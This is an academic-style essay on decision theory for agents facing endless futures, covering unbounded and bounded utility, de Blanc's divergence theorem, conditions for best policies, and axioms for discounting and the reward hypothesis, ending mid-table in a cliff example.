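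The same argument with the signs reversed rules out utilities with no lower bound. Step 3 needs dominance as well as the VNM axioms.

Giving S an infinite utility doesn't help. Russell and Isaacs (2020) point out in *Infinite Prospects* that S is certain to yield something of finite value. If some outcome is better than every finite one, then getting it for sure is better than S. So S is better than every finite outcome and worse than every infinite one, and no outcome is exactly as good as S.

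*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (Christiano, 2022) derives a contradiction without assuming a utility function, or even completeness or transitivity. Suppose outcomes X₀, X₁, X₂, X₃, … are worth, say, 0, 1, 3, 9, …, each more than twice as good as the last, and a lottery L yields them with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛, …. We can replace X₀ with a coin toss between X₀ and X₁, X₁ with a coin toss between X₀ and X₂, X₂ with a coin toss between X₀ and X₃, and so on. Every replacement is an improvement, but the resulting lottery still yields X₀ with probability ½, X₁ with probability ¼, X₂ with probability ⅛, and so on, so it is L again. If improving every part of a countable mixture improves the whole, then L is better than itself.

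His second result needs a weaker principle, which says that if every lottery in a mixture is worse than a given outcome, so is the mixture, and likewise for "better". Suppose the values are 1, −3, 9, −27, … with the same probabilities. The contributions are then 1/2, −3/4, 9/8, −27/16, and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative sum, so the lottery is worse than an outcome worth 0. If we instead leave the first on its own and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, the first contribution and the sum of every pair are positive, so the lottery is better than that outcome.

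### De Blanc's theorem

These arguments matter because an agent with broad enough beliefs faces such a lottery whatever it does, as de Blanc (2018) shows in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, first circulated in 2009.

In his model, an environment is a function that gives the next perception after any finite string of actions, and the agent is unsure which environment it is in. He assumes that the agent assigns every computable environment a positive probability, and that some computable rule gives a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's program. For example, the i-th program might get a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ. Priors like Ray Solomonoff's, which favour environments with short programs, satisfy both assumptions.

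He also assumes that utility depends only on the infinite sequence of perceptions. He calls this perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. Finally, utility must be "computably unbounded". This means that a program can take certain finite openings and certify a lower bound on the utility of every continuation. Among the openings still compatible with what the agent has seen, these lower bounds must have no upper limit. Suppose that a history has utility n if the lamp stays lit for exactly n steps before first going out, and 0 if it never goes out. From an opening with n lit steps followed by a dark one, the program can certify a utility of n.

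The theorem is that if utility is computably unbounded above, every policy's expected utility is either +∞ or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded below, every policy's expected utility is either −∞ or undefined, and if both hold, it is undefined. In the lamp example no utility is negative, so until the lamp goes out every policy has an expected utility of +∞. In all these cases the agent can't choose between policies by comparing their expected utilities.

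The proof uses the fact that some short programs output enormous numbers. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. B is a version of the "busy beaver" function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program that outputs a number m, de Blanc constructs an environment that ignores the agent's actions, reproduces everything the agent has seen so far, and then shows the agent an opening with a certified utility of at least m. In the lamp example, the environment keeps the lamp lit until it has been on for m steps and then turns it off.

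We can compute this environment's code from the program's code, which lets us compute a lower bound on the environment's probability. Let r(j) be the largest reciprocal of these bounds among the first j environments. Since r is computable, B(j) is at least r(j) for infinitely many j. Each time, some environment has a utility at least as large as one divided by its probability, so it contributes at least 1 to the expectation. A series with infinitely many such terms has no finite sum. More evidence doesn't remove the problem, because these environments predict everything the agent has seen, so updating never lowers their probability.

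In the lamp example, each extra step of light adds only 1 to the utility. The expectation still diverges because the probability of an environment depends on the length of its description, and a short description can specify an extremely long time.

### Bounding utility

De Blanc suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. Every policy then has a finite expected utility, though there may still be no best policy. The drawback appears in trade-offs between the size of a prize and its probability. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance that it works is below 1 in 10²¹.

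Someone whose utility is proportional to happy years accepts every trade. If N happy years instead have utility N/(N + 1,000), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, she accepts six trades and refuses the seventh, because she prefers a million years with probability 99.4 per cent to ten million with probability 99.3 per cent. Beckstead and Thomas call such refusals timid. They call someone reckless if she would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a huge one. They prove that every transitive ranking is timid or reckless, whether or not it maximises expected utility.

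Vann McGee objected in 1999 that bounding utility makes us indifferent to the far future. He argued that, for some time t, we should give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting at t for a Snickers bar today. As Russell and Isaacs note, this assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever the rest of one's life is like. That assumption fails if a life with N happy years has utility N/(N + 1,000). A thousand happy years then have utility ½ if they are the person's only ones, whenever they begin, but they add only about one millionth to a life that already has a million happy years.

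This leads to an objection I think is stronger than McGee's, that the value of what we can do here depends on things we can't affect. Beckstead and Thomas argue that improving hundreds of millions of lives in extreme poverty couldn't become trivial just because things went well in remote galaxies long ago. A bound also doesn't stop agents from favoring long shots. In a utopia whose history books are almost certainly accurate, a bounded agent may prefer an action that helps a few people only if the books are fraudulent to one that helps everyone if they are accurate. This is because, if the past was as good as the books claim, the world is already close to the bound and further help adds almost nothing.

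### Limiting the lotteries

The proof of boundedness fails if the agent has no preferences about S. Wakker's extension theorem covers unbounded utility for distributions with a finite mean, including normal distributions. *Utility need not be bounded* weakens Savage's axioms to allow unbounded utility, and anything that satisfies the original axioms still satisfies the new ones. The four VNM axioms can also hold with unbounded utility if the permitted lotteries include all of their finite mixtures but not all of their countable mixtures.

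For a decision-maker with a known, well-behaved environment, this is a good answer. In the growth example, it works if the agent is certain that growth will stay at 3 per cent. But the restriction has to apply to the agent's beliefs as well as to the gambles that others offer it, and de Blanc's agent already has a divergent lottery among its beliefs. To avoid this, it would have to give some computable environments probability zero, or make probabilities fall quickly enough as the stakes rise. Commenters on Christiano's post discuss the second option as a "leverage penalty". An agent that adopts the penalty to avoid divergence lets its values determine its beliefs. Christiano replies to the commenters that the penalty may suit the claim that one's own decision has gigantic effects, but not the claim that the universe is gigantic. He adds that his own uncertainty about the number of happy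 people seems to diverge as the St Petersburg gamble does.

### Comparing differences

Another approach, used in Colyvan's relative expectation theory, compares two prospects case by case and takes the expectation of the difference. The Petrograd gamble beats the St Petersburg gamble by 1 in every case, so the expected difference is 1, even though neither gamble has a finite expectation.

But Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane show in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables* that this kind of comparison can require a preference between gambles with identical probabilities. Let S be a St Petersburg gamble, and let X and Y be gambles that depend on S and a separate fair coin toss. X pays 2 on heads and twice the result of S on tails. Y pays 2 on tails and twice the result of S on heads. X and Y each pay 2 with probability ½, 4 with probability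 ¼, and so on, exactly like S. Together they always pay 2 more than twice the result of S, so the expected differences X − S and Y − S can't both be zero, and the agent can't be indifferent between all three gambles.

X, Y and S are the same lottery in the VNM framework, so no such preference is possible. The method also needs a way to match the outcomes of one option with those of another. Two policies lead to two distributions over infinite histories, but the distributions alone don't determine which history under one policy corresponds to which under the other.

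### Giving up an axiom

Since the proof ends with a failure of continuity, we might drop that axiom. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, works out which preferences are then possible if countable independence still holds, in a version that also covers strict preferences. Each outcome gets a sequence of bounded numbers instead of a single utility, and the agent compares the expectations of the first entries, moving to the next entry only to break a tie. For example, an agent could rank policies by the probability that the button is ever pressed and use expected discounted wages as a tie-breaker. It could also give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but it couldn't give each day's happiness absolute priority over the previous day's forever. Dropping continuity still doesn't allow an unbounded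 total, because countable independence excludes any endless series of outcomes in which each is at least twice as good as the last, compared with a fixed baseline.

To keep an unbounded total over all lotteries, the agent must also give up countable independence. Russell and Isaacs illustrate the consequences with Lin, who values money linearly and holds a St Petersburg ticket. A stranger offers her $100 to swap it for a ticket to a separate St Petersburg gamble, and she pays $50 to travel there. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, so she is certain to end up $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home. People often accept independence in the finite case because it rules out plans like this, and Russell and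 Isaacs see no good reason to limit it to finitely many possibilities. They still find preferences for ever longer lives reasonable, and admit that they aren't sure what to think.

Another option is to ignore very small probabilities. If we apply this rule to single histories, it fails for endless coin-tossing because we would have to ignore every history. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring the best and worst tails of each lottery except to break ties. But under this revised rule, a tiny increase in the chance of saving one life can outweigh any increase in the number of lives saved when the chance is close to the cut-off.

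Christiano thinks that someone committed to unbounded utility should stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty and instead have preferences directly over uncertain states of affairs. He doesn't say what theory would replace expected utility.

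## When does a goal about an endless future have a best policy?

If utility is bounded, every policy has a finite expected utility, but there may still be no highest one, just as there is no highest number below 1. An agent meant to maximize expected utility would then have no policy to choose. Wyeth and Hutter avoid this problem by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that late enough changes to a history make arbitrarily little difference to its utility. With finitely many actions and observations, continuity guarantees that utility is bounded, that a best policy exists, and that after some date hardly anything makes a difference to utility.

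### What continuity guarantees

Wyeth and Hutter's definition applies to one history h at a time. As n grows, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share the first n steps of h must both converge to the utility of h. The definition from Yang and colleagues in the first section looks stricter, because the same number of steps H has to work for every history.

With finitely many actions and observations, the two definitions are equivalent. Suppose no H works for a tolerance of 0.1. Call an opening unsettled if two of its continuations differ in utility by more than 0.1. Then there are unsettled openings of every length. Only finitely many first steps are possible, so one of them must begin infinitely many unsettled openings. One of the second steps after it must do the same, and so on. Following these steps forever gives an infinite history whose openings are all unsettled,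 so utility isn't continuous at that history.

The argument fails if there are infinitely many possible observations. Suppose the first observation can be any whole number n, and utility is n if a lamp is lit at step n and 0 otherwise. Each history's utility is settled after finitely many steps, but no single H works for all histories, and utility has no upper bound.

In the finite case, every continuous utility function is bounded. Continuity gives a length H such that histories with the same opening of length H have utilities within 1 of each other, and there are only finitely many such openings. The agent from the previous section values a history at its total earnings, which have no upper limit, so its utility function can't be continuous, whatever value it gives to working forever.

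To show that a best policy exists, we need to consider only deterministic policies. A policy that randomises is equivalent to choosing a deterministic policy at random, so some deterministic policy does at least as well. Let V be the lowest number that no policy's expected utility exceeds, and take a sequence of deterministic policies whose expected utilities approach V. Infinitely many of them agree on the first action, infinitely many of those also agree on the second action after every possible observation, and so on. This defines a policy π that, for every n, agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence for the first n steps. Policies that agree for n steps give the same probabilities to all openings of length n, so their expected utilities differ by at most the tolerance for n. That tolerance shrinks to zero as n grows, so π has expected utility V.

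This proof does not require rewards, a discount factor, or an environment that the agent can fully observe. The environment can be a weighted mixture of all the environments the agent considers possible, and Wyeth and Hutter use such a mixture to apply the result to a version of AIXI.

For discounted wages between 0 and 1, the date after which little matters is the effective horizon from the first section. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 1 per cent, this horizon is 459 steps. An agent could find the best plan for those steps, act arbitrarily afterwards, and lose at most 1 out of a possible 100. With a tolerance of 0.1 per cent, the horizon is 688 steps.

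### Goals that never fade

Tail goals, such as keeping a lamp lit infinitely often, are about as far from continuous as a goal can be. Gimbert and Horn (2008), in *Optimal Strategies in Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Tail Winning Conditions*, define them slightly more strictly than the first section did: adding or removing a finite opening, and not only changing it, must make no difference. Another name for this is prefix independence, and *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists both "infinitely often" and a minimum long-run average as examples. ("The lamp is lit at infinitely many even-numbered steps" is a tail goal only in the looser sense, because removing one step turns even steps into odd ones.)

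A tail goal is continuous nowhere unless it gives every history the same utility. If it doesn't, there are two histories g and b with different utilities, say 1 and 0. For any history h, we can keep the first n steps and replace the rest with the corresponding part of g. The result differs from g only in its first n steps, so its utility is 1. If we use b instead, the utility is 0. Every opening of h, however long, therefore has some continuations with utility 1 and others with utility 0, so utility isn't continuous at h.

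A goal can thus depend on the whole future in two ways. With discounted wages, every step matters, but later steps matter less and less. With the lamp, only the future as a whole matters, and no finite number of steps does. Only this second, irreducible kind of dependence is incompatible with continuity. The button goal has this dependence only until the first press.

### Always a better policy

Wyeth and Hutter give an example of a utility function with no best policy. The first press of a button, at step t, gives an undiscounted utility of 1 − 1/t, and nothing else gives any utility. Pressing at step 2 gives ½ and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99. Pressing one step later is always better, but never pressing gives 0. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected utility is still below 1 and a late enough press would exceed it.

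If the process ended after n steps, the best plan would be to press at step n. As n grows, these plans converge to never pressing, and no policy does worse than that. Schäl (1975), in *Conditions for Optimality in Dynamic Programming*, studied when the limit of the best n-stage policies is optimal. Continuous utility is enough to make the limit optimal, but here utility drops from nearly 1 to 0 in the limit.

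There may also be no best policy when utility doesn't depend on timing. Suppose an agent can attempt something only once, and an attempt at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t. Success has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0. The expected utilities are the same as before, but the benefit of delay now comes from the environment. If the chance of success were 0.9 at every step, an immediate attempt would be best, even though the utility function would still be discontinuous. So a best policy can exist without continuity, although continuity guarantees one.

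A more extreme case is a box that holds one unit of value and doubles its contents every day until someone opens it. Opening it after n days is worth 2ⁿ, and never opening it is worth nothing. An agent could toss a fair coin each day and open the box on the first heads. This policy has infinite expected value. Waiting a thousand days before the first toss multiplies every possible payoff by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, but the expected value is still infinite.

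Bounding utility is not enough to give a best time to open the box. If N units have utility N/(N + 1,000), opening the box after 10 days has a utility of 0.506 and after 20 days 0.999, and waiting another day is still always better. Discounting alone is not enough either, because with a factor of 0.99 a day, the discounted contents still grow by 98 per cent a day. Bounding and discounting together make utility continuous, and the best time to open the box is then after 16 days, for a utility of about 0.84.

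An agent can lack a best choice even if it acts only once. Suppose it may name any positive whole number N and receives 1 − 1/N. Whatever number it names, a larger one would give it more. An endless process creates the same infinite set of options from just two actions, because the agent can choose when to act.

### Near-best policies

An agent without a best policy can often still do nearly as well as possible. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2020) defines the value of a goal as the supremum, or least upper bound, of the probabilities with which policies achieve it. A policy is ε-optimal if it comes within ε of this value. When the supremum is finite, ε-optimal policies exist for every positive ε, by the definition of a supremum. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, pressing at step 100 is 0.01-optimal. No fixed day for opening the doubling box is near-best, because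 every day falls infinitely far short of the supremum.

The agent's utility function doesn't determine which ε to use, since a smaller one is always better. The agent also has to stick to its plan, because if it reconsiders at every step it may keep postponing the press. Limiting the agent's memory can ensure that a best policy exists. In an environment that looks the same at every step, a deterministic agent with k memory states presses within k steps or never, so pressing at step k is best for it. But if an agent with no memory can randomise, there is again no best policy. It can press with the same probability p at every step, which is worth 1 − p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), or about 0.953 for p = 0.01 and 0.993 for p = 0.001. This value approaches 1 as p falls towards zero, but at p = 0 the agent never presses and gets nothing.

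### When late changes can only hurt

A best policy exists if utility meets just half of Wyeth and Hutter's continuity condition, called upper semicontinuity. This half requires that, for every endless sequence h, the highest utility among the continuations of h's first n steps converges to the utility of h as n grows. The lowest utility among those continuations may stay far below that of h, so late changes to h can lower utility greatly but raise it only slightly.

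"Never do X" is a goal of this kind. It gives a history utility 1 if X never happens and 0 if it does. However long the agent has avoided X, doing it once reduces utility to 0, and nothing afterwards can raise utility again. Wyeth and Hutter write that they must require a type of continuity for an optimal policy to exist, but this goal always has a best policy even though it is not continuous.

The earlier proof needs only a small change. We score each opening of length n by the highest utility that any continuation could have, and let π be the policy we built from a sequence whose expected utilities approach V. For the first n steps, π agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence, so it has the same expected score as they do. Their expected scores are at least their expected utilities, which approach V, so the expected score of π is at least V. As n grows, the scores fall towards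 the actual utilities. If utility is bounded, the expected score of π therefore falls towards its expected utility, which must also be at least V.

A small change in the goal can determine whether the condition holds. Suppose an agent earns a wage of ½ at every step, with a discount factor of 0.9, so its discounted total is exactly 5. It may gamble one wage, once, at a step of its choosing. If it gambles at step t, it gets 1 with probability 1 − 1/t and 0 otherwise. If its goal is a total of at least 5, the goal is upper semicontinuous and the best policy is never to gamble. If its goal is a total of more than 5, it has to gamble, but gambling later is always better, so there is no best policy.

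The number of actions also matters. Suppose an agent must choose a whole number k at every step and then faces a disaster with probability 1/2ᵏ. It can keep the total risk as low as it likes by choosing larger and larger numbers, but it can't avoid risk entirely, so it has no best policy for "never have a disaster". With finite memory, it would keep returning to the same risks and be certain to have a disaster eventually. *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2017) gives an example with infinitely many possible next states where every near-best policy for avoiding a bad outcome also needs infinite memory.

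A total of losses is upper semicontinuous, since further losses can only lower it, but an undiscounted total of gains need not be. This asymmetry is well known in dynamic programming, the theory of planning by stages, and it extends to utilities that don't break down into rewards, which David Kreps studied in 1977. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, I*, the agent has finitely many actions and maximises the expected value of an arbitrary function of the entire sequence of states. Kreps analysed counterparts of problems with only gains and problems with only losses. *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Criteria, II* examines when the agent can do without memory, and shows by example that its definition of a stationary problem doesn't suit generalisations of long-run average reward.

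*Persistently Optimal Plans for Nonstationary Dynamic Programming* (Kertz and Nachman, 1979) proves that, under regularity and boundedness conditions, best plans exist when utility is assigned to whole histories and is never positive, even if it is not a sum over periods. It also shows that a plan is best in the paper's sense exactly when it is "thrifty" and "equalizing". Roughly, a thrifty plan never gives up any of the value that is still attainable, and an equalizing plan eventually turns that value into utility. In the example where first pressing in period t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, never pressing is thrifty, because a value of nearly 1 always remains attainable, but it isn't equalizing, because the agent never obtains that value.

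### Environments with finitely many states

Unless a tail goal is constant, it is neither continuous nor upper semicontinuous, but many tail goals still have best policies in simple environments. One such environment is a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, where the odds of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Gimbert and Horn show that every tail goal that a history either meets or misses has a best policy in this setting. They prove this for two-player games, which include a single agent facing chance as a special case.

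To prove this for a single agent, let the value of a state be the supremum of the probabilities of success from there. The past doesn't affect a tail goal, so this value depends only on the state. We discard all actions that lower it. Because there are finitely many states, there is a smallest positive value, m. The agent follows a policy that is within m/4 of best from every state, and tracks the policy's chance of success given what has happened so far. Whenever this chance falls at least m/2 below the value of the current state, the agent forgets the past and restarts the policy.

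With a tail goal, the agent loses nothing by starting afresh. After each start, the probability of needing another is at most (1 + m/4)/(1 + m/2), which is less than 1, so with probability 1 the agent restarts only finitely often. After the last restart, its chance of success stays above m/2 while it is in a state with positive value. This chance tends to 1 if the agent succeeds and to 0 if it fails, so the agent fails only if it ends up in states of value 0. The remaining actions preserve value on average, so the probability of avoiding those states, and therefore of succeeding, is at least the value of the starting state.

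The best policy may need no memory. *One-Counter Markov Decision Processes* (2009) uses an earlier theorem for tail goals that are also submixing. A goal is submixing if, whenever two histories are interleaved and the result meets the goal, at least one of the two already did. "Light the lamp infinitely often" is submixing, but "Light both the red and the green lamp infinitely often" is not, because one history could light only the red lamp and the other only the green. If a single state offers both switches, a deterministic agent has to remember which one it used last.

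With infinitely many states there may be no smallest positive value, and the theorem can fail. Suppose an attempt at step t succeeds with probability 1 − 1/t, and that success turns the lamp on for good while failure leaves it off for good. The state has to include the time, so there are infinitely many states, and the lamp goal has no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter remark that optimal policies for tail events are "commonly undefined", and refer to their example with the payoff of 1 − 1/t. That example doesn't involve a tail event, because the payoff depends only on the date of the first press. The remark is still reasonable for the agents they study, which consider a vast range of environments possible, but it would be misleading for a robot with a finite model of its surroundings.

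Some tail goals have best policies even with infinitely many states. In an example from *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (2020), staying in state i gives a reward of 1 − 1/i, moving up to state i + 1 gives 0, and the agent wants a high long-run average. One best policy is to stay in state i for i steps before moving on. Starting from state 1, the agent collects a total reward of 4,950 in 5,150 steps by the time it leaves state 100, an average of 0.96. The average goes on to approach 1, which no policy can exceed. The agent needs memory to count the steps, because a deterministic rule that looks only at the current state either settles in one state and averages less than 1, or always moves and averages 0.

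If a tail utility can take more than two values, there may be no best policy even with finitely many states. Suppose an agent in a single state chooses between work and rest at each step, and its utility is the long-run share of steps it spends at work, except that a share of exactly 1 has utility 0. (If the share has no limit, use the lowest level to which it keeps returning.) For any share below 1 there is a higher one that is also below 1, so no policy is best. *Optimal strategies in Markov decision processes with finitely additive evaluations* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example. The agent averages its expected rewards across periods, using weights that add up to 1 over all periods together but are zero for each single period. For one particular choice of weights, a process with finitely many states and actions has no best policy, even if the agent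 may randomise. Earlier results by Abraham Neyman imply that such a process does have a best policy if the weights satisfy a "time value of money" principle, roughly that getting a reward sooner is never worse.

### Best policies without expected utility

Best policies can also exist when preferences don't have an expected-utility representation. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) show this in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* for interactions of a fixed, finite length, such as a conversation between a user and a language model. They assume complete and transitive preferences and one half of independence, but not the VNM continuity axiom. They call this half of independence consistency: if B is at least as good as A, then a mixture of B and C is at least as good as a mixture of A and C in the same proportions. These conditions guarantee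 a deterministic policy that is best after every history that can occur.

One example is an agent that finds any risk of a particular disaster unacceptable. It ranks every lottery with no chance of disaster above every lottery with some chance. It compares risky lotteries only by the size of the risk, and safe ones by expected utility. Another example is an agent that uses a second utility function to break ties in the first. Neither agent's preferences satisfy the VNM continuity axiom, so no single utility function represents them, but both agents have best policies.

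Completeness and transitivity alone don't guarantee a best policy. In the counterexample from Colaço Carr and colleagues, the agent dislikes an action in any lottery where the outcome of the first step is uncertain, but likes it once the first step has turned out a particular way. The best plan from the start is never to take the action, but after that outcome the best plan is to take it, so no policy is best at both points.

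Their proof works backward from the best action at the last step to the best action at the first, which is impossible if there is no last step. The agent that earns 1 − 1/t for its first press satisfies all four VNM axioms and dominance, but has no best policy. The tie-breaking agent still has a best policy in an endless process if both its utility functions are continuous. Any limit of policies that are best by the first function is also best by that function, so we can repeat the earlier argument among those policies to find the best among them by the second.

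## Must rational preferences discount the future?

The VNM axioms don't require an agent to discount the future. An agent that wants a lamp lit infinitely often satisfies all four axioms and dominance, but gives no weight to any particular step. An agent that cares only about its wage at step 100 satisfies them too, although it gives step 100 more weight than step 1. Discounting follows only from further axioms, most of which relate the value of a history to the value of what remains after its first step.

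### Stationarity and separability

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, studied preferences between endless programmes of consumption without risk. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* sets out his postulates in symbols. One is separability, or the absence of complementarity over time. The agent's ranking of two first-period outcomes must not depend on what follows, and its ranking of two continuations must not depend on what came first. Another is stationarity. If two streams begin with the same outcome, the agent must rank them as it would if we removed that outcome and moved everything else one period earlier.

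Koopmans also assumes that small changes in consumption make small differences to utility, that the first period sometimes matters (sensitivity), and that there is a best and a worst programme. Separability makes the value of a stream depend only on the value of its first outcome and the value of its continuation. Stationarity lets the same function U measure both the stream and the continuation:

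U(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = V(u(x₁), U(x₂, x₃, …)).

From these postulates Koopmans derives impatience, a preference for having the better outcome sooner, for certain broad classes of streams. The reason is easiest to see when V is a sum, so that U(x₁, x₂, …) = u(x₁) + γU(x₂, x₃, …) with a constant γ. If γ is 1 and some outcome has a nonzero u, each extra copy of that outcome at the front changes the total by the same amount, so the total has no bound. If γ is above 1, adding steps at the front magnifies the differences between continuations without limit. So if there are a best and a worst stream, γ must be below 1, unless γ is 1 and u is zero for every outcome.

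The lamp goal is this exception. Adding a step to the front of a history doesn't change its value, so γ is 1 and u is 0. The goal is stationary and bounded, but it violates sensitivity.

Continuity, as defined in the previous section, rules out a discount factor γ of 1. If two continuations differ in utility by d, putting the same n steps before each makes the difference γⁿd. The resulting histories agree for n steps, so continuity requires γⁿd to shrink to zero as n grows, which means γ must be below 1.

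Larry Epstein extended this analysis to lotteries in 1983. *Choquet expected utility across time* (2019) credits him with axioms for discounted expected utility over an infinite horizon when the probabilities are given. In his general version, the agent's ranking of lotteries over the future doesn't depend on the past, but its ranking of present options may depend on the future. Each outcome x then has a reward r(x) and a factor γ(x) that multiplies the value of everything after it. Suppose x has reward 1 and factor 0.9, while y has reward 2 and factor 0.5. Then y is better if the future is worth 0 (2 to 1), but x is better if the future is worth 10 (10 to 7).

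A constant discount factor requires a further assumption, that the agent doesn't care how the present and the future are correlated. Suppose a fair coin decides between x followed by a future worth 10 and y followed by a future worth 0. Swapping the futures gives a second lottery with the same odds for the present and for the future, so an agent with a constant factor has to be indifferent between the two. An agent without a constant factor can value the first lottery at (10 + 2)/2 = 6 and the second at (1 + 7)/2 = 4.

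### The reward hypothesis

A related idea in computer science is the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton stated in 2004. It holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a reward, a number the agent receives at each step. Bowling and colleagues tried to determine which preferences the hypothesis covers.

If the reward may depend on the entire past, the VNM axioms are enough. Let h·t be the finite history h followed by one more step t, where a step is an action together with an observation. We define the reward for that step as the increase in utility:

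r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

The rewards along a history then add up to its utility, if we give the empty history utility 0. But the agent may need to remember its entire history to compute each reward. Suppose the agent's utility is the number of different stamps it has collected. A stamp earns a reward of 1 if it is new and 0 if it is a duplicate, and the agent needs a record of every earlier stamp to tell which it is.

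A Markov reward depends only on the latest step. To guarantee one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the lottery A with step t placed before each of its histories. The axiom is that every step t has a number γ(t), from 0 to 1, such that the agent prefers t·A to t·B by γ(t) times as much as it prefers A to B. An indifference between two mixtures expresses this without mentioning amounts of preference:

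1/(1+γ(t)) (t·A) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) B ∼ 1/(1+γ(t)) (t·B) + γ(t)/(1+γ(t)) A.

For example, if γ(t) is 1, an agent facing a fair coin toss between A and B doesn't care whether t comes before A or before B.

By the VNM theorem, the two mixtures have the same expected utility. Multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives

u(t·A) + γ(t)u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t)u(A).

Now let A be a single history h and let B be the empty history, with utility 0. Writing r(t) for the utility of t alone, we get

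u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly gives a history the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …. Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, so preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. We can calculate r(t) and γ(t) from the utilities of short histories. If t alone has utility 10 and t twice in a row has utility 19, then r(t) is 10 and γ(t) is 0.9.

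The stamp collector violates the fifth axiom. A red stamp and a blue stamp are each worth 1, so the agent is indifferent between them. If another red stamp comes first, the red-red history is still worth 1 but the red-blue history is worth 2. The difference in value goes from 0 to 1, which multiplying by a factor cannot produce.

However, the axiom doesn't require impatience. The goal of pressing a button at least once satisfies it on finite histories. A press has a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0, and any other step has a reward of 0 and a factor of 1, so the agent is indifferent to when the press comes. A constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A factor of 1 at every step gives total reward or, if the better policy is defined as the one that stays ahead from some step on, average reward.

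### Other routes to a reward

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh start from an axiom that is easier to grasp, memorylessness. If two lotteries over continuations start from the same state, the agent must rank them the same way whatever happened before. So if a step t leads to that state, and t·A means taking that step and then facing lottery A, u(A) and u(t·A) represent the same ranking of the lotteries A. By the VNM theorem, two such representations can differ only in their zero and their unit. Therefore u(t·A) must equal r(t) + m(t)u(A), where the reward r(t) is the change of zero and the positive multiplier m(t) is the change of unit.

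The stronger axiom, additivity, fixes every multiplier at 1. Changing the opening of a history must then preserve both the ranking of its continuations and the size of the differences in utility between them. A discount factor of 0.9 violates this axiom because adding a step at the start shrinks those differences by a tenth. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, who propose the axiom, point out that we can move the discount into the environment. If an otherwise endless process has a 0.1 chance of stopping after each step, its expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total of the original process.

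In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis considers preferences over outcomes that each pair a starting state with a policy. He assumes that these preferences don't depend on the past, and that policies which produce the same process are equally good. He also assumes dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank plans for tomorrow the same way before and after today's action. Under these assumptions, the value of an outcome is again a reward plus a multiple of the future's value.

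| Source | Main condition added to the VNM axioms | Factor on the future |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1 |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
| *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* | Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | Positive, with discounting in the long run |

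Of the conditions in the table, only horizon continuity forces discounting. Bowling and colleagues present memorylessness as equivalent to their own axiom, temporal γ-indifference, once they let the factor γ exceed 1. But the equivalence holds only when γ is positive. After pressing the button, the agent with the button goal is indifferent between continuations that it ranked differently before the press, so it satisfies temporal γ-indifference with γ = 0 but violates memorylessness.

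A discount factor above 1 makes the future count for more than the present, which may seem absurd. Pitis's 2019 paper recounts that Epstein and Richard Meyer excluded such factors by assuming that all histories have bounded utility, including those that repeat one step forever. Pitis replies that some of these histories are impossible. A chess player, for example, has no reason to evaluate a game in which White plays the same pawn move every turn.

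He also shows that a policy can have a finite value when a factor exceeds 1. Suppose each step along a path earns 1 and multiplies the value of the future by 1.5, but the agent then has a one-half chance of slipping onto a path worth nothing. The value v of trying to stay on the first path satisfies v = 1 + 1.5 × ½ × v, so v is 4. The total is infinite only if the agent never slips, which has probability zero.

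### The cliff example

The same paper has an example in which a single discount factor can't represent preferences that look reasonable. An agent walks forever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back. Its utilities include the following:

| Route | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path forever | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path forever | 0 |
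| Stay on the high path forever | 50 |
| Start on the middle path and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start on the middle path, wait one step, then jump | 70 |
| Start on the high path and jump down twice at once | 70 |
| Start on the high path, wait one step, then jump twice | 60 |

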